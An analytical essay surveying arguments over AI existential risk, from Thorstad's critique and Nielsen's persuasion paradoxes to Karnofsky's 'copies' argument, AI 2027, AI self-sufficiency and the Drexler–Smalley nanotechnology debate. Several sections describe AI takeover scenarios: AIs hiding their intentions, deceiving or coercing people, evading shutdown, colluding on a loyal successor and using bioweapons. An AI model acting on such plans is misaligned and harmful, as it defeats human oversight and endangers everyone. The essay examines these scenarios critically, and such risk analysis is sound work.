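David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, sees a suspicious pattern in the whole study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. He calls it "regression to the inscrutable". Pierson and Gibert, in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, read his description back to him: effective altruists "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.)

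According to Thorstad, researchers studied earthquakes, supervolcanoes, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war, and found that none was likely to kill everyone. He complains that they then moved their worry to future AI and future biotechnology, where there is far less evidence, when they could have concluded that extinction was less likely than they had feared. He agrees that if the risk this century is high, it has to come from sources like these. But he sees no independent reason to think it is high, so when study lowers the estimate of one risk, he takes that as a sign that it would lower the others too.

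Gibert compared this to checking a book for errors. If you know that one of its fifty sentences is false, and the first forty-nine turn out to be true, you should be very suspicious of the last. Without that knowledge, forty-nine true sentences suggest a careful author, and the last one is probably true too. In Thorstad's view, people who worry about AI behave as if somebody had told them the book contains an error.

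Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, noticed the same pattern but doesn't think it has to involve a mistake. When people first hear about a possible threat to human survival, he suggests, they might reasonably give it something like a 10 percent chance of being as bad as it sounds. If they could then study it properly, they would end up less worried about nine times in ten. Their estimates therefore usually fall for threats they can study and stay near 10 percent for those they can't, so they end up most worried about the threats they understand least. Garfinkel accepts that people who work on AI risk would probably find, if they could think about it clearly, that it isn't such a big deal. He still thinks it can be rational for them to focus on it, because they can't rule out that thinking about it clearly would make them much more worried.

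Thorstad's five reassuring cases do little to undermine modest estimates of AI risk, but they count a good deal more against people who find each new threat likely. If every alarming threat had a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as it sounds, five in a row would be false alarms about 59 percent of the time, so somebody who gives AI a 10 percent chance could mostly ignore his list. If every such threat had an even chance, five false alarms in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that AI belongs to the same class of threats as earthquakes, which is generous to Thorstad.

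Kraus notes that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature, partly because a misaligned AI might not succeed, since "intelligence is not the same as power". Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gets past a series of obstacles, and Kraus points out that a real AI might fail at any of them, especially if people made them harder. Since Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable only as an illustration, the story can't justify their confidence that an AI would succeed. Kraus also warns sceptics not to conclude that they have won the argument, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

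Some defenders of the risk case argue that even a 1 percent chance of an enormous loss makes the stakes enormous, no matter how many credible models imply that nothing will happen. Thorstad calls this the nontrivial probability gambit in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), and answers that a strong and unlikely claim needs extensive argument before we give it even 1 percent. He is right that a number doesn't become reasonable just by being small. But a figure of one in a million would need an argument too, and people disagree about where to start. Garfinkel observes that some seem to start near 50 percent and ask for evidence that AI *won't* kill everyone, while others, including him, start low and expect arguments for going higher.

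Past warnings might help settle where to start. Pierson pointed out to Thorstad that effective altruists had worried about pandemics before COVID-19, and about AI before most people did, but granted that early fears about nanotechnology might count against them. Thorstad wouldn't count the first two as successes, because the warnings were about pandemics and AIs that could end humanity, and nothing of the kind has happened. This is a fair way to score the warnings, but nobody alive could ever have a record of correct extinction warnings. The record is better evidence about the judgement of the people who gave them, and here Thorstad emphasises the fears about nanotechnology. By his account, Yudkowsky once feared self-replicating nanobots so much that he thought only a superintelligence could save us, and he founded the Singularity Institute to build one. The nanobots never came, and Yudkowsky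 went on to warn that the superintelligence would kill us, a change of mind that does count against his judgement.

Risks can also become easier to study. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that the case for existential risk from AI was more speculative than the case for any other major risk in the book. When the host of the podcast episode *#131 Toby Ord* asked whether that was still true, Ord said it was "certainly less speculative now".

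### Three reasons why a good case might still be vague

*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) offers reasons why defenders might not have shown a convincing mechanism, besides the one critics tend to assume, which is that they don't have one. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, takes the risk very seriously but finds the arguments on both sides weak. He came to think this is more the fault of the subject than of the people arguing about it, and he describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it harder for them to persuade others.

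A convincing recipe for disaster is itself dangerous. The most direct way to show that a superintelligence could end the world is to describe, step by step, how to do it. Clear instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would be a much better argument than saying that an AI might discover them, but they would also let anyone build one. Even filling in a few missing steps would help an attacker. Nielsen quotes an AI investor who complained that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things would go wrong. Nielsen understands the frustration but thinks we should be glad of the vagueness.

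This is a good reason to keep some details secret, but secrecy also makes a claim harder for others to check. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, recalls struggling to get effective altruists to tell him what threat they saw from engineered pandemics. He relied instead on published arguments, such as those behind Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that such a pandemic causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and found them weak. When he pressed people for more, he told Pierson and Gibert, they said the details were an information hazard, meaning they would be dangerous to spread. He asked a senior figure in the movement why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no answer. The question was sensible, because people with security clearances can check a claim without publishing it.

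Outsiders can't learn much from the absence of published recipes for catastrophe, since they would see none whether or not anybody had one. Nielsen says in a footnote that a lack of detailed scenarios would be a reasonable argument against a danger from meteors or natural pandemics, but not a compelling one here, because people have good reasons not to write them. By the same reasoning, the lack of scenarios isn't evidence that a dangerous route exists.

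The next paradox is that a convincing warning changes the outcome, so it can end up looking like a false alarm. Nielsen suggests that if somebody around 1940 had published a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. He gives climate change as a real example. Use of renewable energy has recently grown by about 15 percent a year and use of fossil fuels by a few percent at most, partly because of climate fears.

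This matters for Thorstad's list, since some dangers may have receded because people acted. Nielsen mentions the ozone hole, which the Montreal Protocol largely dealt with. But that possibility doesn't excuse a vague warning. A forecaster can say what will happen if nobody acts, explain why, and let others check the reasoning. The explanation is just as good if people then act. Chemists could check how certain gases destroy ozone without waiting to see whether the ozone layer disappeared.

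The last paradox resembles Vinge's problem of writing about characters smarter than their author. Nielsen argues that if people can describe a route to extinction in detail, then by definition it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so we can't describe the routes that only a superintelligence could find. He adds that we can still foresee some limits. A superintelligence won't prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics, and it probably won't solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every possible program whether it will ever stop.

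Nielsen's definition covers thinking of a route, but an attacker also has to carry it out. People can describe plenty of projects that they don't have the workers, speed or coordination to finish. A vast number of tireless AIs might manage one of these, even if a human expert could follow the whole design. Defenders of the risk case could therefore describe a project of this kind, which other people could check but a clever criminal couldn't carry out.

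It also follows that a defender can't attribute the same gap in a story to both secrecy and superhuman insight. Publishing the missing step might be dangerous if people could work it out, but then finding it wouldn't take a superintelligence. If only a superintelligence could find it, people have nothing to withhold. The emailed-protein story has gaps that only a superintelligence is supposed to fill, since Yudkowsky published the outline himself and left the protein design to the AI. Anyone who leaves out a step should be able to say which reason applies.

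Nielsen insists that the paradoxes hold whether the fears are well founded or "total baloney", and that they hinder arguments against the risk as much as arguments for it. A sceptic can't refute a superhuman mind's plans one by one, or safely publish a study of which dangerous recipes almost work. The paradoxes explain why both sides argue so vaguely, and they give both sides a reason to be less sure. A defender of the risk case still can't be as confident as if the missing mechanism had been supplied. Discussing scenarios can still be useful, though. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, criticises and improves a rough bioweapons scenario to develop the arguments on both sides.

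### Doing the engineering with stated assumptions

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, turns the demand for a mechanism into a research programme. It divides a common forecast into two claims. The first, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible, is that AIs will improve very quickly once they do all AI research themselves. The second is that enough of these AIs could then build astonishing technology within a few years. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, expects molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light a year or two into the process. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how good the AIs might be and hardly at all about how difficult the technologies are, although stories about nanofactories depend on both.

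In the proposed method, a researcher first defines one technology concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. The researcher then makes assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing power each one needs, and what equipment they have for acting on the physical world. The researcher uses these assumptions to estimate how long the workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. Changing the assumptions shows which ones affect the estimate.

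Engineers have done similar work without the AI assumptions, under the name exploratory engineering. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket. He calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen could get a rocket into space, but gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Tsiolkovsky had no detailed plan for building a rocket, but anybody who knew the physics could check his calculations. Critics of attack stories could reasonably accept a mechanism at that level of detail. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that the failures might make the method look worse.

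Epoch AI knows of only one public study that adds explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size in weeks. Epoch AI prefers this sort of work to arguments from nature, such as the observation that a population of fruit flies can double in days. That observation proves that physical things can multiply quickly, but not that an AI's factories would.

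Epoch AI also answers the objection that we can't model a superintelligence any more than a beginner can predict a grandmaster's moves. If a study showed that a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could do it too. This is Yudkowsky's lower-bound argument, but based on a calculation instead of a plan that only seemed workable to its author.

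The inference works in only one direction. If the study found that the billion experts would fail, it couldn't refute the general capability claim, because a smarter AI might still find a shortcut. It would show that this technology needs insight beyond that of the best human experts, not just a huge amount of skilled work. Defenders would then have to argue that such insight is attainable. At present they can switch between appealing to greater insight and appealing to more skilled work without saying which they mean.

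Epoch AI's method estimates how long a technology would take to build. A risk case would also have to address whether an AI could build it when the people who own the factories might notice and interfere, so the researcher would need to add assumptions about secrecy and opposition, and vary those as well. Epoch AI also names "super bioweapons" among the technologies whose difficulty almost nobody has worked out, and publishing the details of how to build one would again risk giving readers a recipe. Binder can show every step of a solar power system, but for a weapon, a responsible researcher might publish only the assumptions and the final estimate, and readers would have to trust whoever had checked the steps in between.

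## The view that ordinary means would be enough

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe agree with the critics that a case for the risk needs a mechanism, but they think an ordinary one is enough. In their scenarios, AIs win using money, hired workers, computers, factories and robots, which everybody already understands. In one version, the AIs don't have to be smarter than people.

### Outnumbered by copies

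Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the best-known version, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), for his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. He leaves aside why they would want to, and asks the reader to suppose that people, for some reason, keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He mentions the usual argument that a superintelligence would be overwhelmingly good at hacking, persuasion and invention, but says the danger doesn't depend on it, because AIs with roughly human abilities could win if there were enough of them.

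His estimate of those numbers uses figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power it would take to build an AI that can transform the world. He imagines an AI, arriving around 2036, that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of

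10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years. So the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

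The figure of 300 million is only as reliable as the two guesses behind it. It shrinks if AI turns out to be easier to train. If developers could reach the same ability with only 10^26 operations, and each copy still took as much computing power to run, the same calculation would give about 30,000 copies. Copies of a single AI would also tend to make the same mistakes, which 300 million different people would not. Karnofsky's argument could still hold with far fewer copies at the start, since they could multiply, but people would then have longer to notice them.

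Karnofsky agrees that switching off the servers, the obvious defence, would make things harder for the AIs, and he describes in an appendix how they might get around it. They would need an "AI headquarters", his term for a place where they could safely run servers and factories. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting one for them, so that on paper it belonged to humans. Or they might exploit security holes in a company's computers, so that managers saw AIs apparently doing company work. Meanwhile most AIs would behave well until enough of them could act together, just as would-be rebels avoid hopeless attacks on their government, so he doesn't expect warning signs to save us. He also doesn't think it would be safe to run only a few AIs, because any that got loose would find plenty of unused computing power on which to copy itself.

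He asks readers who can't see how programs without bodies could hurt anyone to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most of us would worry about them.

But those humans are all on the same side, and Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would be too. To the objection that many companies and governments will have AIs that keep each other in check, he answers that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That's true only if the AIs side with each other against us. If half of them worked faithfully for people, there would be a war between two armies of AIs, which humanity might well survive. Copies of one AI might share a goal, but it is less clear why AIs from rival companies would. So Karnofsky doesn't have to defend any exotic technology, but he has to defend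 a claim about cooperation that Yudkowsky doesn't need for a single superintelligence.

### Why the nanofactory might come too late

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published a reply to "AGI Ruin" in 2022 that listed where he agreed and disagreed with it. Yudkowsky often describes an AI that easily builds nanotechnology and overpowers everyone after a single failure. Christiano thinks this would happen if somebody magically handed us an extremely powerful AI tomorrow, but is very unlikely in reality. He argues that by the time any AI can defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed us in more boring ways or have transformed human research and development.

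Christiano's objection would stand even if nanofactories were possible. It isn't very reassuring, since he put the chance of people losing control in this way at about 20 percent, with extinction somewhat less likely. His earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes people losing control without any special weapon, as AIs spread through the economy and eventually fail together.

Christiano's objection depends on AI improving fairly gradually, so that weaker systems have time to change the world before the strongest arrive. People who expect an AI to improve itself from mediocre to overwhelming in a few weeks can reject the objection, but they need an argument for that jump, just as he needs one for gradual progress.

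### A robot economy first

In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one of these duller routes almost month by month. They admit that guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They guessed anyway because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they merely claimed that the AI would be intelligent enough to find a way to win. They aren't attached to the details, and they invite readers who think the story goes wrong to write their own versions from that point.

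In the story, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against it. With a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. (In an alternative ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.) Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to officials by giving them excellent advice. The writers avoid claiming that an AI could talk anyone into anything, and say the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

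In 2028, Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while China's AIs persuade Beijing that the US is doing the same. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs plan the factories and direct human workers through phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor that is supposed to serve everyone, but the deal is really between the AIs. The successor does not kill people until mid-2030, when they have become an obstacle to further building. It then uses biological weapons and drones.

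Whether ordinary means would be enough depends on how fast the robot economy grows. The human economy doubles about every twenty years. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences could double in less than a year, since a car factory makes its own weight in cars in that time. They mention that some plants and insects double in weeks, but growth in their scenario speeds up about thirtyfold, which would mean doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the robot economy would grow only eightfold between mid-2028 and mid-2030. To match the human economy by then, it would need to start at about an eighth of the human economy's size. One secret workshop would be too small a start, so the two governments have to hand over a large part of existing industry. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to the way countries converted car factories to make planes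 and tanks in the Second World War.

*AI 2027* describes extraordinarily capable AIs using ordinary tools. OpenBrain runs about 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. Together they match the working time of 15 million people. This is a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure, but each copy is already better at AI research than any human, and Agent-5 is better still. Readers who doubt that intelligence translates so easily into political influence and good factory design will doubt this scenario for much the same reasons as the nanofactory story.

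The AI also needs a lot of help. The committee has to keep it running, the President has to refuse a treaty, generals have to give up control of weapons, and investors have to provide trillions of dollars. Late in 2027, Agent-5 holds back from an open coup because people could probably still shut it down. This dependence gives humanity many more chances to stop the AI than a week-long protein plan would, although Kokotajlo and colleagues give people their own reasons to want each step. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has objected that people's defences would improve too. The dates matter much less. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI good enough to replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is still later than in the scenario.

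### Doing without people

The AI in *AI 2027* builds robots before it kills people because it needs somebody or something to keep its computers running. This need is the hardest problem for anyone who argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe without exotic technology. Today, people mine the materials for AI chips, make the chips and run the power stations, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running.

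In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AIs would need robots to repair the power supply, the chips and the buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. An AI that knew how to do all this would still fail if people had kept the physical work for themselves and it had no robots to take over. Cotra thinks AIs could become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not will within ten, because companies will race to automate their own production.

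She also points out that AIs might control the world while still depending on people for physical work. AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, but an AI that ruled over human workers would already have defeated us in Karnofsky's sense. So evidence that AIs will need people for another fifty years is a good reason not to expect extinction before then, but a much weaker reason not to expect a takeover.

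Self-sufficiency also explains why Yudkowsky resists calls to talk about engineered pandemics instead of nanotechnology. Many people find nanotechnology far-fetched, and some of his sympathisers prefer pandemics as an example because they are closer to known biology. He told a commenter that pandemics "aren't a locally valid substitute" for nanotechnology in his argument. A superintelligence needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers running, and a pandemic would kill the people without supplying the manufacturing. His own candidate was modified algae, which he described as tiny solar-powered factories that already copy themselves and that an AI might repurpose to build computers.

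He is right about the logic, but it doesn't follow that an AI would need something like nanotechnology to do without people. Others in the discussion suggested that it could wait for us to build enough robots and automated power plants, or could keep a small human workforce alive under threat while it built replacements. Yudkowsky denied that a moderately smart AI could use existing robots to rebuild a collapsed world economy, but he rather expected that a superintelligence could. By his own account, then, a superintelligence could probably replace people using only ordinary machines.

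In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee try to estimate how long AI would take to become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within twenty years. His median guess is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. He once visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company behind them had grown a lot, but the robots still weren't everywhere, even though they had needed no great technical breakthrough. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out is a poor replacement for a human body, which can work for decades.

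Lee also thinks that much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. He suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of us might need decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on this sort of knowledge, because doing so is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

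The conversation is most useful on how many people AIs would still need. Cotra guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AIs. Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99 percent of the work in many jobs, but people would still have to be in the right places to do the rest, such as at a mine in Chile if a vital material comes from there.

Suppose the supply chain that AI depends on needs 30 million people today. If 99 percent of the work were automated, an AI would still have to keep 300,000 people around the world alive and cooperative. At 99.99 percent the number falls to 3,000, and Cotra says that relying on a small group of coerced people or willing defectors then becomes a serious possibility. The last 1 percent of automation therefore matters more to the risk of extinction than most of the first 99. Cotra wants to map the whole supply chain in detail and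 track the number of people it needs as that number shrinks. Critics could check this number years before any AI was in a position to attack. Lee would watch humanoid robots instead. If robotics advances quickly but companies build few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still have an essential role.

These estimates assume that AIs would have to keep something like the present industry going. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, disputes this. In an online exchange, a critic told him that most stories of AI takeover wrongly treat logistics as trivial, because without human industry the power grid would fail within days and any robots the AI had would break down within weeks or months. Byrnes asked him to imagine that everyone had died, and that the only AI left was about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and ran on one chip with a solar panel and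 two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty houses, and each new set would run another copy of the AI. They could also build more robots from scavenged parts. The AI would need a long time to get a chip industry running, but chips and solar panels can last for decades. It could also use simpler, slower methods than those of today's factories, whose methods make sense only because they keep costs down.

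The two disagree mostly about how much computing power a dangerous AI would need. If it needs a data centre, the critic is right that it would shut down when the grid fails. If it can run on one chip, losing the grid hardly matters, and the AI has decades instead of days. A single modern AI chip can reach Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second, so Byrnes's assumption isn't eccentric. But an AI might not want to stake everything on two scavenging robots if it could wait a few years and have millions. Byrnes gives a good reason to think an AI might be able to survive human extinction earlier than Cotra's definition suggests, but a weaker reason to think it would take the risk.

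### What nanotechnology adds

The case for extinction requires that the AI be able to do without people. A large enough robot economy would make that possible just as nanotechnology would, so nanotechnology is not logically necessary to the case. In the original argument, nanotechnology lets the AI reach that point quickly and secretly, starting from almost nothing. Without it, the AI would probably have to wait years for industry to become automated, and most of the building would happen in public.

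Nanotechnology could improve a hostile AI's odds of success by making it faster, because people would have less time to discover its plan and stop it. Suppose the chance of their doing so is 20 percent each year. An AI that needs a week will succeed more than 99 percent of the time, while one that needs ten years will succeed about 11 percent of the time. Those who think ordinary means would be enough can reply that a patient AI would do nothing suspicious for most of those years, as in *AI 2027*, so the yearly risk might be far below 20 percent. They would then be relying on the AI's ability to hide its intentions instead of its ability to build things quickly.

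Speed also matters to Yudkowsky's claim that people must align the first superintelligence correctly because they won't get a second try. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* objects that even if nanobots are possible, developing them would take focused physical research in the best human-run laboratories. If that is right, people would get a second try while the AI still needed them. Someone who stops believing in the nanofactory can therefore still think that AI might kill everyone, but can't be nearly as sure that people would have no chance to correct a first mistake.

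### Disasters without an AI attack

Two other arguments for AI catastrophe don't involve an AI attacking anyone, so the problem of doing without people doesn't arise in the same way.

Nielsen thinks people worry too much about whether AI will escape human control and too little about the power it will give to whoever uses it. His central worry is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that is easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that such recipes exist. Nobody knows of one yet, but Nielsen mentions mirror bacteria as a candidate. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, and some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Several researchers who had worked towards mirror life have publicly given it up for this reason.

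In Nielsen's argument, the motive comes from people. Some leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, wanted to bring about the apocalypse, and the cult had programmes for chemical and biological weapons. It killed dozens of people, not millions, and Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence it lacked. People like this may not care whether anyone keeps the power stations running afterwards, so a pandemic could be enough to cause the catastrophe Nielsen fears, though not the one Yudkowsky describes.

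Nielsen argues that a well-behaved AI wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody else would build or modify one that helped with anything. If many people had the recipe, very few would need to be dangerous. If a million groups had it and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one did.

The best reply, as Nielsen himself says, is that people would respond as they usually have, by controlling dangerous equipment and materials, watching for suspicious groups and using AI for defence. He thinks this will work well at first but that AI may uncover dangers faster than institutions can adapt. His argument assumes that there is a way to destroy the world cheap enough for a small group to use, and that defenders wouldn't be ready in time. It therefore depends more on a particular technology than Karnofsky's argument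 does, since Karnofsky's army of AIs could do without such a method.

The other argument, made by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is that companies, governments and culture could stop serving human interests without any weapon or anyone intending harm. These institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, shop and complain, but also because the institutions have always needed them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AIs can do all of this more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and those that insist on using humans will lose out to competitors.

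Losing influence in one area could then make it harder for people to resist losing it in another. A company could use its profits from AI to lobby for looser rules, and a government funded by taxes on such companies would have less to fear from angry citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people permanently unable to influence their own future, and perhaps unable to survive, even if no AI ever planned it. People would also make the AIs self-sufficient, because each step toward that would be profitable.

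This argument depends on the political and economic claim that institutions look after people largely because they need them, and that votes, laws and property wouldn't be enough once that need had gone. It requires neither an attack story nor the capability premise, since no AI has to try to win. The historical evidence is mixed. Governments funded by oil often listen less to their citizens, who provide little of the state's revenue. But Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, and many countries support retired people generously though few of them still work. Retired people have votes and savings, however, and they live among working people who expect to grow old. There would be no such workers in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where everyone would be retired.

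## Does the nanofactory story hold up, and what follows if it does not?

A nanofactory would give a hostile AI speed and secrecy that a robot economy could not, so it matters whether the emailed-protein story could work. The story requires four things. The AI has to design proteins to order, and the proteins have to assemble into a useful first machine. That machine has to lead to others built from harder materials. All this has to happen fast, with few trials.

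### What Drexler argued

Yudkowsky took the idea of the nanofactory, and most of the steps for building one, from K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "assemblers", devices that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. He made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. It describes a computer-controlled factory small enough to fit on a desk. Conveyors carry molecular parts, and positioning devices of various sizes join small parts into larger ones until the factory has built something visible, which could be another factory. The machines would use mechanosynthesis, which means causing a reaction by mechanically bringing molecules together at a chosen spot, rather than letting them collide at random in a liquid or gas as chemists normally do. Much of the attraction is productivity,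 because moving parts a million times smaller can repeat their motions about a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery does about a million times as much work.

*Nanosystems* is exploratory engineering, like Tsiolkovsky's calculations about rockets. Work of this kind can show that a design breaks no known physical law and estimate how well the finished machine would perform. It can't show how to build the first one with today's tools, how long that would take, or whether practical problems will get in the way. A contributor to *The hard limits of hard nanotech* similarly describes the book as mainly an attempt to show that certain abilities beyond those of biology are feasible. In terms of Yudkowsky's lower-bound argument, the book supports the claim that machines this powerful could exist. It gives much less support to the claim that an AI could get them, and none to the claim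 that it could get them in a week.

The machines in the book also differ from those in Yudkowsky's 2022 version, which copy themselves in the open air. Drexler wrote in 2003 that his nanofactories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators but argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need them. Drexler has said that the early statements behind fears of runaway replicators were obsolete by the time of *Nanosystems*. A nanofactory might still build terrible weapons. But a machine that operates outdoors has to find its own energy and raw materials, and an analysis of an indoor factory doesn't show that it could.

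### Proteins to order

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Yudkowsky's early critics doubted that even a superintelligence could predict the shape. He thought this was the hardest step in the plan, and argued only that an AI could do it for proteins chosen to be predictable. AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, then predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. In a reply to *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, Yudkowsky said that its style of argument would also have ruled out AlphaFold 2.

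This is a fair point against anyone who moves from "I can't see how an AI would do it" to "an AI couldn't do it". But AlphaFold 2 learned from a database of structures that biologists had spent decades determining in laboratories. Its success shows that an AI can replace an experiment when people have already done many similar ones, and nobody has a comparable database for nanomachines. Another commenter pointed out that AlphaFold 2 still made errors, especially in long loops, and was much weaker at predicting how proteins behave when they interact, as the parts of a machine must. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 has since improved on this but has not fully solved it.

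Designing a protein is also a different task from predicting its shape, because a designer starts with a job and needs a sequence that will do it. Progress in design has been fast too. In 2025, the developers of BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to stick to a chosen target, reported that 10 to 100 percent of its designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. The same year, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published new enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions, whose measured structures closely matched the designs. The group still had to make and test many candidates to find good ones.

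People can already design proteins for some simple jobs, and a superintelligence could probably do much better. Getting the proteins made is a separate problem, because many firms that sell custom DNA screen both orders and customers.

### A first machine

The first machine in the story has to build different things according to the instructions it receives, whereas a protein that sticks to a target does only one thing. One example in nature is the ribosome, the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and links amino acids into proteins. Yudkowsky has called ribosomes "general assemblers". titotal (2023), in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, objects that a ribosome only makes proteins. But those proteins go on to build nearly everything else in a living thing, so the example shows that a small programmable machine can lead to a great variety of products.

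A biologist who commented on *For FAI* called life a template for what is possible at the nanoscale, and life doesn't look much like a factory. Cells build from a few dozen standard parts in water, use a lot of energy on maintenance, and make mistakes constantly. The biologist estimated that about one in ten of the large proteins in a human body has an amino acid out of place. Cells can tolerate such small errors. Another commenter answered that people once knew only birds, and then built jets. Engineers, unlike evolution, aren't limited to designs that improve step by step on what came before.

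I think both are right, and the second claim is plausible but unproven. Researchers haven't built a protein machine that makes other machines to order. According to Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, they can fold DNA into planned shapes, make simple molecular machines, design proteins with AI, and run laboratories where robots plan and carry out experiments on materials. Ventura still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

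### From proteins to something harder

Most informed doubt concerns the next step, from soft protein machines to hard ones. The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, gave the classic version of this doubt. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men argue about it.

Smalley had written that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed any. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours without help, and enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers. Smalley then argued that an assembler using something like an enzyme has to work in water and can't make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials of modern technology. If it works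 without water, he said, it relies on chemistry that has "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that precise positioning would replace water and enzymes, because molecules that never meet can't react in unwanted ways. Smalley responded that two molecules pushed together will usually react, but seldom in the way you want, and that reactions that work reliably like this would make "a very, very short list".

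Drexler won the argument about fingers, but Smalley's dilemma about water is a much stronger objection, and it applies directly to the emailed proteins. The first machine in the story works in water, and the later ones make things that can't form in water. Drexler's own plan also starts with machines in solution and uses each generation to gain more control over the next, so at some point it has to move out of water. In his letter, he says this will take "a multistage systems engineering effort", which is honest but doesn't explain how to do it.

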